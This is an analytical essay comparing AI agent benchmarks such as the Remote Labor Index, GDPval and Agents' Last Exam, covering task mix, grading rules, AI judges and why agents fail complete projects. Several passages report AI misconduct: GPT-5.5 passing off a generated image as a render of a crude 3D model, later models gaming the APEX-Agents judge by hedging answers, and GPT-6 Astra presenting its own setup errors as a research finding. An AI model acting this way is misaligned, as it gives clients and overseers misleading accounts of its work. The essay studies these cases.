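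The mix of outputs the tasks require differs somewhat from the work these professionals do. Before building the benchmark, the team surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers about their work. The consultants spent 15% of their core working time preparing and giving presentations, yet only six of the 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit one. This probably raises the agents' scores, since the three highest-scoring models did 5 to 7 points worse on tasks that required a file than on those that required a message, though the file tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

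However, Mercor made tasks harder after trying them on leading models. This selects against easy work more directly than the RLI's exclusion of writing, because it changes individual tasks. Brand and Burnham consider it unclear how much the changes made the tasks unlike ordinary professional work. APEX-Agents therefore combines a format that suits language models with tasks made harder for them, so it is not surprising that its early scores fell between those of GDPval and the RLI.

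### How close the RLI is to real freelance work

Mazeika and colleagues claim that the RLI is more representative of freelance work than earlier benchmarks. They also call it a "highly representative" sample of remote knowledge work and say their filtering shifted the mix of projects only slightly. Scale AI went further in its launch post, using the phrase "true distribution" of tasks.

Working times provide fairly good evidence that the RLI's projects are about as large as ordinary freelance jobs. The researchers looked at 275 jobs completed by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers. The average time per job was about the same as for the RLI's projects, and more than twice the average for GDPval or for HCAST, an earlier benchmark of software tasks.

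The evidence on the type of work is weaker. The researchers had an AI model sort the RLI and GDPval projects into software, research and writing, or other work, and they sorted HCAST's tasks by hand. GDPval and HCAST consisted largely of software, research and writing, while most of the RLI fell under "other". For Upwork, the model sorted only the names of the 64 categories. Each category therefore counts once, however many jobs it contains, so chemical engineering gets the same weight as web development. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a count of actual jobs would lean more toward software.

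The same problem probably affects writing. Four of Upwork's 64 categories, or 6%, are for writing, while Remote's figures suggest that writing makes up 10% to 15% of posted projects. Counting categories instead of jobs makes Upwork look less like GDPval and more like the RLI.

Remote's figures also suggest that the RLI contains far too much media and design work. The closest equivalents of its seven largest categories make up at most 36% of the projects in Freelance Informer's table, against 75% of the RLI. The categories don't match exactly (the table lists animation but not video editing), but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Marketing, the largest entry in the table, is almost absent from the RLI, whose makers excluded both of Upwork's main marketing categories. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* lists full-stack web development, virtual assistance, data analytics and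 graphic design among the skills clients look for most, but only graphic design is among the RLI's seven largest categories.

The claim that the RLI is closer to freelance work than earlier benchmarks is still reasonable, because the RLI's projects come from real commissions, are about the right size, and include kinds of work that other benchmarks barely cover. But the RLI covers only 23 of 64 categories and leaves out writing because AI is good at it, so it is not highly representative of remote work. GDPval has too little media work and the RLI has too little writing, so an agent's success rate on a fair sample of computer-based freelance projects in October 2025 was probably somewhere between its scores on the two. If the illustration above is roughly right, that rate was much closer to the RLI's, and even at 14% agents would have failed six out of seven projects.

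The best RLI score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. A change in the mix of work can't explain that rise, because the benchmark had the same 240 projects throughout.

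## How each benchmark decides that a piece of work passes

The benchmarks also use different rules to decide whether an AI's work passes. The same work could pass under one rule and fail under another, so a stricter rule might explain part of the low scores on the RLI.

### Grading an RLI project

An RLI grader reads the brief, looks through the input files and the human professional's deliverable, and then examines the AI's deliverable. The grader gives the AI's work one of three ratings, with a written reason:

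1. It satisfies the brief less well than the human's work, or its quality is much lower, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It is as good as the human's work at satisfying the brief, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the human's work.

A 2 or a 3 counts as a pass. Mazeika and colleagues told graders to think like a reasonable client so that personal taste wouldn't affect the result. A grader who dislikes a logo's colors should still pass it if an ordinary client would be happy to pay for it. Graders also had to excuse small faults in the AI's work that the human professional's work shared, such as leaving out something unimportant.

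The researchers first tried rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader marks as met or not. They dropped the rubrics because work could meet every criterion and still fall short of a professional standard, especially in design. For example, a rubric for the earbuds project might require five MP4 clips, a visible battery swap and a left-right marking. A crude animation that no company would put in an advertisement could meet all three requirements. Judging the work as a whole catches that kind of failure, but the result depends more on the grader.

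Graders had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average, while the work itself took professionals 29 hours on average. Reviews could be this short because the instructions told graders to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. For example, if a client asked for an eight-minute video and got eight seconds, the grader could fail it without checking the lighting.

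A majority vote of three graders decided each project. (An appendix mentions two or three evaluations per project, so presumably the third grader was needed only when the first two disagreed.) The vote matters a lot when successes are this rare. Suppose that a single grader wrongly passes 3% of bad work. Among the 234 projects that Manus failed, that would produce about seven undeserved passes, more than the six it earned. If graders make such mistakes independently, the chance that at least two out of three make one on the same project is

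3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.26%

which is less than one undeserved pass in 234 projects, even before the researchers' recheck of every pass.

The 5.8% upper limit on wrongful rejections comes from the number of projects in the researchers' second check, which was 50. If graders wrongly failed a share f of the work, the chance of finding no mistakes in 50 cases would be (1 − f)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when f is 5.8%. The researchers rechecked all the passes but only a sample of the failures, so any remaining mistakes probably make the score slightly too low.

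### Why 94.4% agreement is weak evidence

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time on the automation rate. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails. Imagine two graders who never open a file and each pass a random 2.5% of projects. The share of projects on which they agree would be

0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 95.1%

This is slightly higher than the agreement between the real graders. They were not guessing, and the rechecks are good evidence that they were mostly right, but the 94.4% figure adds little to that evidence.

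The same project also measured agreement on a harder task, in which graders compared two AI deliverables to calculate Elo scores. Graders could prefer either one or call them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers, and picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Most disagreements were therefore about whether a difference was big enough to matter. Such disagreements had little effect on the results in October 2025, when most of the AI work was clearly bad. They matter more for a model like Fable 5, which passed 38 projects in July 2026 and probably came close on others. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

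### How GDPval's rule compares

GDPval's graders work in the occupation that the task comes from. They see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, which they rank. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three deliverables per task from each model and had three experts grade each one, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model. The win-or-tie rate is the average over these comparisons, without a majority vote. Experts took more than an hour on average for each comparison, over five times as long as the RLI's graders, even though GDPval's tasks are much smaller.

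The experts were also not supposed to know which work came from an AI. Style sometimes revealed it, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. RLI graders knew which work was an AI's, and their training covered typical AI faults, such as unreadable text in images. This may have made them harsher. Mazeika and colleagues report no blind regrading to measure the effect, and the two co-authors who rechecked the failures presumably also knew the work was an AI's.

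The RLI and GDPval have very similar pass rules. The RLI nominally has two conditions, since the AI's work must match the human's and also be acceptable to a client. But the researchers only kept projects where the human's work was acceptable, so work that matches it should nearly always be acceptable too. The RLI's rule is more lenient in one respect, because work that satisfies the brief can pass even if its quality is a little lower than the human's, whereas a GDPval grader who slightly prefers the human's work records a loss. Brand and Burnham also treat GDPval's win-or-tie rate as the measure closest to the RLI's automation rate.

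Counting ties as passes can't explain much of the gap. GPT-5.2 won 50% of its GDPval comparisons and tied 21%, but passed at most 2.5% of RLI projects. If every tie counted as a failure, its GDPval score would drop from 28 times its RLI score to 20 times.

Grading mistakes can't explain much of it either. Human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on GDPval, so some of the models' wins must be undeserved. GPT-4o, a much older model, had a rate of 12.5%. Suppose that all of its wins and ties were mistakes, and that graders were equally generous to GPT-5's bad work. The share of GPT-5's work that really matched the professionals' would then be

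(38.8% − 12.5%) / (100% − 12.5%) ≈ 30%

which is still 18 times its RLI score. And this correction is too harsh, because graders made mistakes in the other direction too. OpenAI had other experts look at a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. In 23% of their ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was actually better.

The same follow-up shows how far a loss on GDPval is from a rejection. The experts rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, with about 3% in the catastrophic category. That leaves roughly 48% in the most common category, "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work but the human's was stronger. If every GDPval deliverable that an expert considered usable had counted as a pass, GPT-5's score would have been about

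38.8% + 61.2% × (48% + 23%) ≈ 82%

A rule based only on whether the work is acceptable would have widened the gap between the benchmarks. The RLI's rule also requires the AI to match the human, so the comparable figure is between 39% and 82%, probably near the lower end.

Brand and Burnham say it's unclear, for both benchmarks, how well graders judged work as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial features. This could matter for GDPval, where Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout. But a bias toward superficial features would have to be enormous to turn a rate near 2% into one near 40%. The pass rule and the grading therefore explain little of the gap between GDPval and the RLI, unless RLI graders were far harsher than their instructions called for.

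### All-or-nothing grading and partial credit

Similar rules can affect different kinds of work very differently. When graders accept or reject a whole deliverable, one serious fault can lead them to reject otherwise good work, and a project with more parts has more places for a fault. Under partial credit, where the score is the share of requirements met, the same work can still score high.

Suppose that a project has 20 requirements, that an agent has an 85% chance of meeting each one, and that its failures are independent of one another. Its average rubric score is 85%. The chance that it meets all 20 is

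0.85²⁰ ≈ 3.9%

The same agent therefore scores 85% or 4%, depending on the rule. The table shows how the rule changes the score at other success rates. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any agent.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average rubric score | Projects with all 20 requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 83% | 2.4% |
| 85% | 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
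| 99% | 99% | 82% |

As an agent's success rate on each requirement improves, the all-or-nothing score barely moves at first and then rises very quickly. Going from 83% to 91% per requirement would raise the score from 2.4% to about 15%, close to the increase in the best RLI score between October 2025 and July 2026. An agent can therefore make a lot of progress that the automation rate doesn't show, and a later jump in the rate can come from a fairly modest improvement.

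Real failures are not independent, though, and APEX-Agents shows how much difference this makes. Its tasks have between one and ten criteria, averaging about four, and Vidgen and colleagues published scores with and without partial credit. Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% without partial credit and 39.5% with it, while GPT-5 scored 18.3% and 32.9%. If GPT-5 had a 32.9% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would have passed at most about 10% of tasks, even allowing for the 171 tasks that have only one or two criteria. It did better because its failures cluster. It met no criteria in 47% of its runs and met all of them on other tasks.

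So all-or-nothing grading cut GPT-5's score on APEX-Agents by a factor of 1.8, much less than the 23-fold gap between GDPval and the RLI. That factor would probably be larger for projects with 20 or more requirements, but clustering would keep it below the 22-fold difference in the first example.

Mercor's earlier benchmark used partial credit for its headline score. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, with an average of about 15 criteria per task. GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.0%. In one example task, a private equity firm wants to buy a European distributor of heating and cooling supplies, and the model must calculate five figures for each of two possible sale dates. Each figure is one criterion, so a model that gets all five right for the first date and none for the second scores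 50%. That might save an analyst some work, but the firm would still need the figures for the second date.

A score of 67% therefore does not mean that GPT-5 completed two thirds of the tasks. If each task had 15 independent criteria, GPT-5 would have met all of them on well under 1% of tasks. The real share is surely higher because missed criteria cluster in the same tasks, but Bencheck and colleagues don't report it.

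The difference between the two rules is still large for much newer models. Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer versions of both leaders, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

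The scores in the original APEX-Agents and GDPval papers don't include partial credit, so partial credit doesn't explain why they are higher. APEX-Agents doesn't compare agents' work with human work. It grades only what Mercor's experts considered essential, often a single number, so a correct answer passes even if it is poorly presented.

### Elo, dollars earned and autoflation

Because the automation rate is insensitive near zero, the RLI has three other measures.

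Elo gives agents credit for getting closer to an acceptable result. Graders also compare the overall quality of the two deliverables, but this decides the result only if both agents completed the project. With Manus at 509 and the human professionals at 1,000, the odds in favor of the human's work are

10^((1000 − 509)/400) ≈ 17 to 1

This means Manus should win about 5.6% of the time, more than twice its automation rate of 2.5%. The numbers differ because the researchers fitted all the Elo scores at once, using comparisons between AI agents as well as comparisons with people, and such a fit does not match every pair's record exactly. Based on the 2.5% alone, the odds against Manus would be 39 to 1 and its score would be about 364. Elo scores are therefore better for tracking progress among agents than for measuring how far agents are from human performance.

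Dollars earned is the total price that humans charged for the projects an agent completed. It gives more weight to big jobs, but a few of them dominate the total. The most expensive project cost $22,500, so an agent that completed only that one would earn 13 times as much as Manus earned by completing six. About 5% of the projects have no recorded price and add nothing to the total.

"Autoflation" measures how much AI has lowered the price of getting all the projects done. For each project, the client takes the cheapest acceptable option, whether that is the human or one of the AI agents:

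autoflation = 1 − Σ min(cost(H), minⱼ cost(AIⱼ)) / Σ cost(H)

Here cost(H) is the human's price and cost(AIⱼ) is the cost of running agent j. If an agent fails a project, its cost counts as infinite, so the client never chooses it. Take three made-up projects and two agents:

| Project | Human | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest acceptable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $5 | $3 | $3 |
| Dashboard | $300 | fails | $10 | $10 |
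| Animation | $1,600 | fails | fails | $1,600 |
| Total | $2,000 | | | $1,613 |

Autoflation is 1 − 1,613/2,000, or about 19%. Agent B's automation rate is 67%, but most of the money is in the animation, which still needs a person. Scale Labs describes a similar measure called "cost savings", which averages the percentage saved on each project. For agent B this would be about 65%, because the logo counts as much as the animation.

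The published earnings imply that autoflation in October 2025 was roughly between 1.2% and 4.6%. The lower figure applies if Manus completed every project that any other agent did, and the upper figure applies if no two agents completed the same project, counting the two versions of GPT-5 that the team tested as separate agents.

Even these small savings are overstated, because the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking. Running an agent cost $2.34 per project on average, or about $560 for all 240. Someone would also have to check all 240 deliverables to find the six good ones, which were worth $1,720 in total. At 11.4 minutes each, that would take one person 46 hours. A client who had a good idea of which projects an agent could handle would spend much less on failed attempts and checking.

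### The July 2026 test of an AI judge

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could replace human graders. The judge, an agent built on a leading model, inspected the human's and the AI's deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

The team calibrated the judge on four older systems: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human graders had passed 3.3% of the four systems' combined work, and the team set the judge's pass threshold to produce about the same overall rate. They then used the judge with that threshold to grade two newer models.

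| Model | Pass rate from people | Pass rate from the AI judge | Projects passed (people / judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 15 / 43 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 20 / 45 |

The judge passed at least 28 projects from GPT-5.5 and at least 25 from Opus 4.8 that people had rejected. Calibration had made its overall pass rate correct for the older systems, but a judge could reach that 3.3% rate by passing 32 of the 960 older deliverables and still be wrong about many of those 32.

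According to the Center for AI Safety, the judge makes errors because judging this work takes the same skills as doing it, including operating professional software, and agents are still weak at that. For example, GPT-5.5's attempt at the apartment project included an attractive picture of the new bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to discover this. Newer models probably produce more work that looks right on the surface, which would explain why the judge's error grew as the models improved.

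However, the judge ranked the models well. Its order had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only a few models to rank. The judge also understated the gap between the two newer models, putting it at two projects instead of five.

OpenAI had a similar experience with an automated grader for GDPval. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. But it was based on GPT-5, and it agreed with people less often when grading work from more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favor their own output. They used human experts for GDPval's headline scores and recommend that others do the same.

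These results don't mean that the APEX-Agents scores are inflated by a factor of two or three, because that benchmark's judge, Gemini 3 Flash, has a much easier task. It checks one criterion at a time, such as whether an answer contains the right figure, and a separate program extracts the contents of any files. Vidgen and colleagues compared 747 of its verdicts with those of human experts and found 11 errors, an accuracy of 98.5%. Seven errors favored the agent and four went against it. Gemini 3 Flash was also the top-scoring model, but there was no clear sign that it favored its own work, which it wrongly passed on one of 84 criteria.

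This check is limited because it used answers from models available in early 2026. The RLI judge was also accurate on average for the models its makers calibrated it on. Later models did exploit the APEX-Agents judge by hedging their answers, which led Mercor to replace it. A benchmark with an AI judge therefore needs new human checks for each generation of models, especially if people use its scores to estimate how much work AI can do. For ranking models, as GDPval-AA does, an AI judge is probably good enough if it doesn't favor models related to it.

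Human graders produced all of the RLI's published scores up to 15.8%. The 41.3% for Fable 5.2 that Hinchcliffe cites from Anthropic is comparable with those scores only if people graded that work too. If an AI judge graded it and inflated the score as much as the one in the July test did, human graders would have given it between 14% and 18%, hardly any improvement on Fable 5.

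## What a complete project demands of an agent

The RLI's graders had to write down why they rejected a piece of work. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons from about 400 evaluations into four categories, which roughly show where in a project agents went wrong.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
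| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Missing parts, videos cut short, no source files |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The shares add up to 113.7% because some deliverables had more than one fault. Every deliverable had at least one, so at most 13.7% were recorded with two or more. The real overlap is probably larger, since graders could stop at the first flaw that made the work unusable, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. So poor quality is probably more common than the table shows.

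The shares also give a rough idea of how much agents would have gained by handing over complete files that opened. At most 53.3% of the deliverables were incomplete or unusable. Suppose that Manus, with its score of 2.5%, had the same mix of faults as the agents in general. Suppose also that it had avoided all the missing and broken files, and that the repaired work had passed as often as the rest. Its score would then have been

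2.5% / (1 − 0.533 × 0.975) ≈ 5.2%

This estimate is about double the agent's actual score, but still far below GPT-5's 38.8% on GDPval. It is probably too high, because agents presumably left more gaps in the harder projects. Most of the work that was complete and whose files opened still wasn't good enough.

### From the brief to the finished files

The apartment project, which calls for bathroom designs, furniture layouts and technical plans, shows how many things a worker has to get right. The client supplies 12 files. The scanned floor plan is in metric units, but the furniture plans have to show feet and inches. For a door between the living room and the veranda, the brief refers to a separate image of measurements, so an agent that only traces the scan might leave the door out. Floor plans that did not match the client's sketches were among the typical failures in 2025. None of the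 table's four categories covers misunderstanding the brief, so readers can't tell from it how many projects went wrong this way.

The worker then has to choose the right software. The client wants an editable 3D model and technical drawings as DWG files, which require a 3D modeling program and a drafting program, not an image generator. Agents chose the wrong tool often enough that the graders' training covered it. For example, they used image generators for projects that required vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size because they consist of lines and curves instead of pixels. The childlike drawings may also come from a poor choice of tool, since an agent that draws by writing code will tend to use circles and rectangles.

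The apartment brief calls for at least 27 files, not counting images of wall finishes. They include nine renders (pictures that software computes from a 3D model), three boards showing materials, six furniture plans and four technical plans. Many agents delivered far less than the client had ordered. The eight-second video, for example, may have come from an agent that generated one clip and stopped. Some agents could use Google's Veo 3 video generator, which made clips of about that length.

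The files also have to be consistent with one another. The worker must pick one of the six furniture layouts as the final one, and the lighting, electrical and floor plans all have to fit it. A human designer would normally build one model of the bathroom and render every view from it, so the tiles and sink stay the same from each angle. An image generator makes each picture separately, so the room may change from one picture to the next. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies especially in work made with such tools. Inconsistency is the least common of the four faults, but this may be partly because a project with only one output file offers few chances for it.

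More than one in six deliverables had a technical fault, such as the wrong file format. The agents had a list of the formats that the graders could open, so a lack of information doesn't explain the wrong formats.

A worker who checks the result can catch mistakes from all of these steps, for example by playing the video and noticing that it is too short, or by opening the exported file and finding it empty. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to verify their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where someone has to look at the result and try it out. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take screenshots of its files and inspect them, but it still completed only five projects. Telling a model to check its work helps little if it can't see what is wrong with a drawing or can't fix it.

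### What agents completed in 2025

The successful projects were mostly creative work with sound or images, along with some writing and data collection. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated the vocals from the accompaniment in a song, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also produced acceptable logos, advertisements and reports, and wrote code for interactive charts. The six agents' scores add up to only 25 passes, some of them probably on the same projects, so these examples don't reliably show what agents could do.

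Mazeika and colleagues attribute the successes to skills that models already had, since the hard part of these projects was mainly processing text or creating images. In these projects, one tool can also complete most of the task. An image generator can make a whole logo in one step, and existing software can separate vocals without the agent having to listen to the song. The agent has few files to keep consistent, and errors have few places to spread.

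Two briefs in the paper show the difference between projects that suit agents and projects that don't. In one, the client wants a dashboard about happiness around the world, with a map that shades each country by its score and a second chart that highlights whichever country the visitor selects. All the data is in one spreadsheet. The work is mostly code, and an agent can check much of it by comparing the numbers on the page with the spreadsheet. The paper does not give the agents' results on this brief, but it does show a simple web visualization that Sonnet 4.5 completed.

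The other client wants a browser game called Mega Merge, in which players combine falling objects. This is also a coding project, but the objects have to bounce convincingly, the music has to be relaxing, and the controls have to work with both a mouse and a touchscreen. The game must also stay under 5 MB. You can't tell from the code whether the game is pleasant to play or the graphics look professional. Web games that worked but had poor graphics were among the typical failures.

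This helps to explain why the same models did so much better on GDPval, whose research and writing tasks are more like the reports and charts that agents completed on the RLI than like the apartment or the game. However, media and design projects tend to be the ones with many linked files and results that someone has to look at, so the RLI alone can't show whether agents failed because the projects were complete or because they were visual.

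### The bathroom picture of July 2026

Nine months after the first results, the Center for AI Safety published attempts at the apartment project by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 next to the human professional's work. The floor plans were more accurate and the 3D models more detailed than in earlier attempts, and Fable 5's were the best of the three.

GPT-5.5 made the attractive bathroom picture for this project with an image generator. The Center calls the render faked because the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. The example doesn't show whether the agent first tried to render its own model.

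A client relies on a render to preview the design. If the picture doesn't come from the 3D model, the client may approve a bathroom that isn't in any of the files. The client also can't get a second view of the same room, or see it with the sink moved, because there is no usable model to change. The picture might be good enough for a mood board, but a builder couldn't work from it.

An agent that checks its own work faces the same difficulty as the AI judge, because comparing the picture with the 3D file takes the same skill with design software that the agent lacked when it built the model. The Center found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output and rarely examine it critically, so for the July tests it added a second agent as a critic.

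Fable 5's work had subtler problems. In another project, a client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic renders in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs had a crude rounded shape that looked unprofessional up close. The third project was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed it in 2025, and the newer models produced smoother animation that followed the voice-over better. The Center judged that none of Fable 5's three deliverables would be acceptable as finished work.

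In these examples, Fable 5 failed because its work fell short of professional quality, not because files were missing or broken. That fits the estimate above that fixing the files alone would have made little difference. But the Center chose the examples, and it has not published a new count of faults to compare with the 2025 count.

### Questions, revisions and company context

Even these projects are simpler than the jobs that the freelancers originally did. The agents' instructions included "Do not ask any questions." The earbuds brief had four features but five clips, and a freelancer could have asked what the fifth clip should show, while the agent had to guess.

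A freelancer can also show the client a draft and revise it. Some of the human professionals' files may therefore include changes that a client asked for, while the agents had to submit finished work without client feedback. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the agents.

UpBench gives some idea of how much revisions could help. After a freelancer's written feedback, GPT-5 completed about 17% of the jobs it had failed at first. If feedback had led it to complete the same share of its 236 failed RLI projects, its score would have risen from 1.7% to about 19%. That estimate is surely much too high, because UpBench consists of simple jobs, on which a failed attempt is more likely to be a near miss. Telling an agent that its animation looks childish won't help if it can't animate. Even 19% is only half of GPT-5's score on GDPval, which didn't allow questions or revisions either.

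The RLI also left out some difficulties that a freelancer would have faced. The researchers asked the freelancers for anything missing from the brief or the files. In some projects the human's work had features that the brief didn't mention, and the researchers told graders in notes to ignore them. An agent therefore never had to notice that a client had forgotten to send something, or persuade a client that a request was a bad idea. It also didn't have to coordinate with colleagues or know how a company had handled similar work before.

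These omissions matter for judging whether an agent could replace a worker. But like the RLI's other exclusions of difficult work, they can't explain the low scores in October 2025.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to supply some of the missing company context. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

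The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The researchers consider every task a failure, since Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it.

A failure similar to the bathroom picture occurred when GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a manager who read only the write-up might have believed it.

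Extra context did not always help either. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made a chart so full of information that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one from the same assignment. The models generally did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

The six models that Hong tested in November, including the two that top Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, also fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

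These results support the idea that finishing a job is much harder for agents than doing most of it, but the evidence is limited because the tasks are few and all come from one research organization. The lack of any passes is also less striking given how the tasks were chosen. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Leaving out work that AI can already do lowers the score, as the lack of writing projects does in the RLI.

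### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger and broader benchmark of complete projects, led by the University of California, Berkeley. Its 1,490 tasks come from 55 fields, including finance, medicine, engineering and film. They are based on projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. The published scores come from the public tasks, which are about a tenth of the total.

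Projects in the benchmark had to be whole pieces of work rather than single operations. Applying a color filter to a video would be too small, but moving a running cheetah into footage of a different race qualifies because the worker has to track the animal, cut it out, insert it and match the colors.

Every task also needs a result that a program can check, although AI judges assess a minority of outputs, such as video. The makers would therefore reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, which has no correct answer, but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy's maps, characters and events with the original's.

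Most tasks have a basic condition that the work must meet to earn any points. For instance, the instructions for a cutting machine must not make the tool collide with anything. If they do, the score is zero, however accurate the rest is. Work that meets the condition earns partial credit for quality, but it passes only with full marks.

GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest pass rate in the paper, at 24.0%. Its results differed greatly across the benchmark's three overlapping groups of tasks.

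| Group | Tasks | Passed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term: tasks that current agents can partly do | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum: at least one task from every field | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam: the hardest tasks | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

In the easiest group, GPT-5.5 earned nearly two thirds of the available credit but finished fewer than four tasks in ten. This is the same pattern as in Epoch's tests. The hardest group is different, because with an average of 11% the agent was not just missing a final correction. (Some of that work may have been better than the score suggests, since one broken basic condition wipes out all the credit.)

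Sun and colleagues also studied the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. In about three quarters of them, it misunderstood the task or chose a poor approach. They conclude that a lack of specialist knowledge was a bigger problem than difficulty carrying out the steps. Agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used dedicated software. A third of the public tasks are meant mainly for programs with a graphical interface, but most agents rarely used such programs.

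This is consistent with the RLI's list of faults, which describes what was wrong with the files, not why. An agent that doesn't know how architects work may leave out a plan or draw it badly, which a grader would record as incomplete or poor-quality work. But agents may also have preferred scripts because they were weak at operating software through a screen, even when they knew which program was right.

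Scores have risen quickly since June. The benchmark now has a version with 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the project, publishes a ranking called *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first, with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4% with partial credit. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 follow, each with a pass rate of 43.4%.

The new version doesn't seem to be easier. Berkeley RDI, which co-leads the benchmark, reported in *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass rate of 30.6% on the original tasks. Snorkel AI lists the same model at 30.3% on the new ones. This comparison covers only one model, and the effort settings differed, but most of the rise from 24.0% to 45.9% probably reflects better agents.

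Agents' Last Exam and the RLI both tested three of the same models in the same basic scaffolds, which helps separate the difficulty of complete projects from the RLI's other features.

| Model and scaffold | Agents' Last Exam, original version | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | 8.3% |

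GPT-5.5 passed almost four times as large a share of Agents' Last Exam as of the RLI, even though the RLI's testers gave it more time and a critic. Agents can therefore score higher on complete projects than they do on the RLI. A likely reason is that Agents' Last Exam mostly leaves out work without a checkable answer, while many RLI projects depend on whether an animation or a room looks professional.

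GPT-5.5 also had a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on GDPval, so its gap between GDPval and the RLI splits into two similar steps:

84.9 / 6.25 = (84.9 / 24.0) × (24.0 / 6.25) ≈ 3.5 × 3.8

The first step goes from GDPval's smaller tasks to complete projects with checkable results, and the second from those to the RLI. The split is rough because the benchmarks also differ in fields and pass rules, and Agents' Last Exam includes very hard tasks by design. Still, it suggests that the demands of a complete project explain a substantial part of GPT-5.5's gap, but not all.

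The second step is much smaller for Fable 5, whose two scores are 22.0% and 15.8%. Given the number of tasks, that difference could be due to chance. Whatever made the RLI's projects especially hard for GPT-5.5 affected Fable 5 much less.

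## Whether longer projects explain the low score

The length of the RLI's projects is probably the most common explanation for its low scores, and Brand and Burnham gave it as one reason in February 2026. An average RLI project took a person 29 hours, compared with 7 for a GDPval task and 2 for an APEX-Agents task.

### How long the projects took

Most of the projects were much shorter than the average of 29 hours. Mazeika and colleagues report a median of 11.5 hours, so half of the projects took one and a half working days or less. A few very long projects pull the average up, including one that took 450 hours, or about eleven weeks of full-time work. That project alone raises the average by about two hours.

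The hours roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The mean and median are enough to work out how wide that curve is:

σ² = 2 × ln(28.9 / 11.5) ≈ 1.84

Here σ, about 1.36, is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The shares below are estimates from this curve, not counts of projects.

| Human time | Estimated share of RLI projects |
|---|---|
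| Up to 2 hours | 10% |
| 2 to 7 hours | 26% |
| 7 to 40 hours | 46% |
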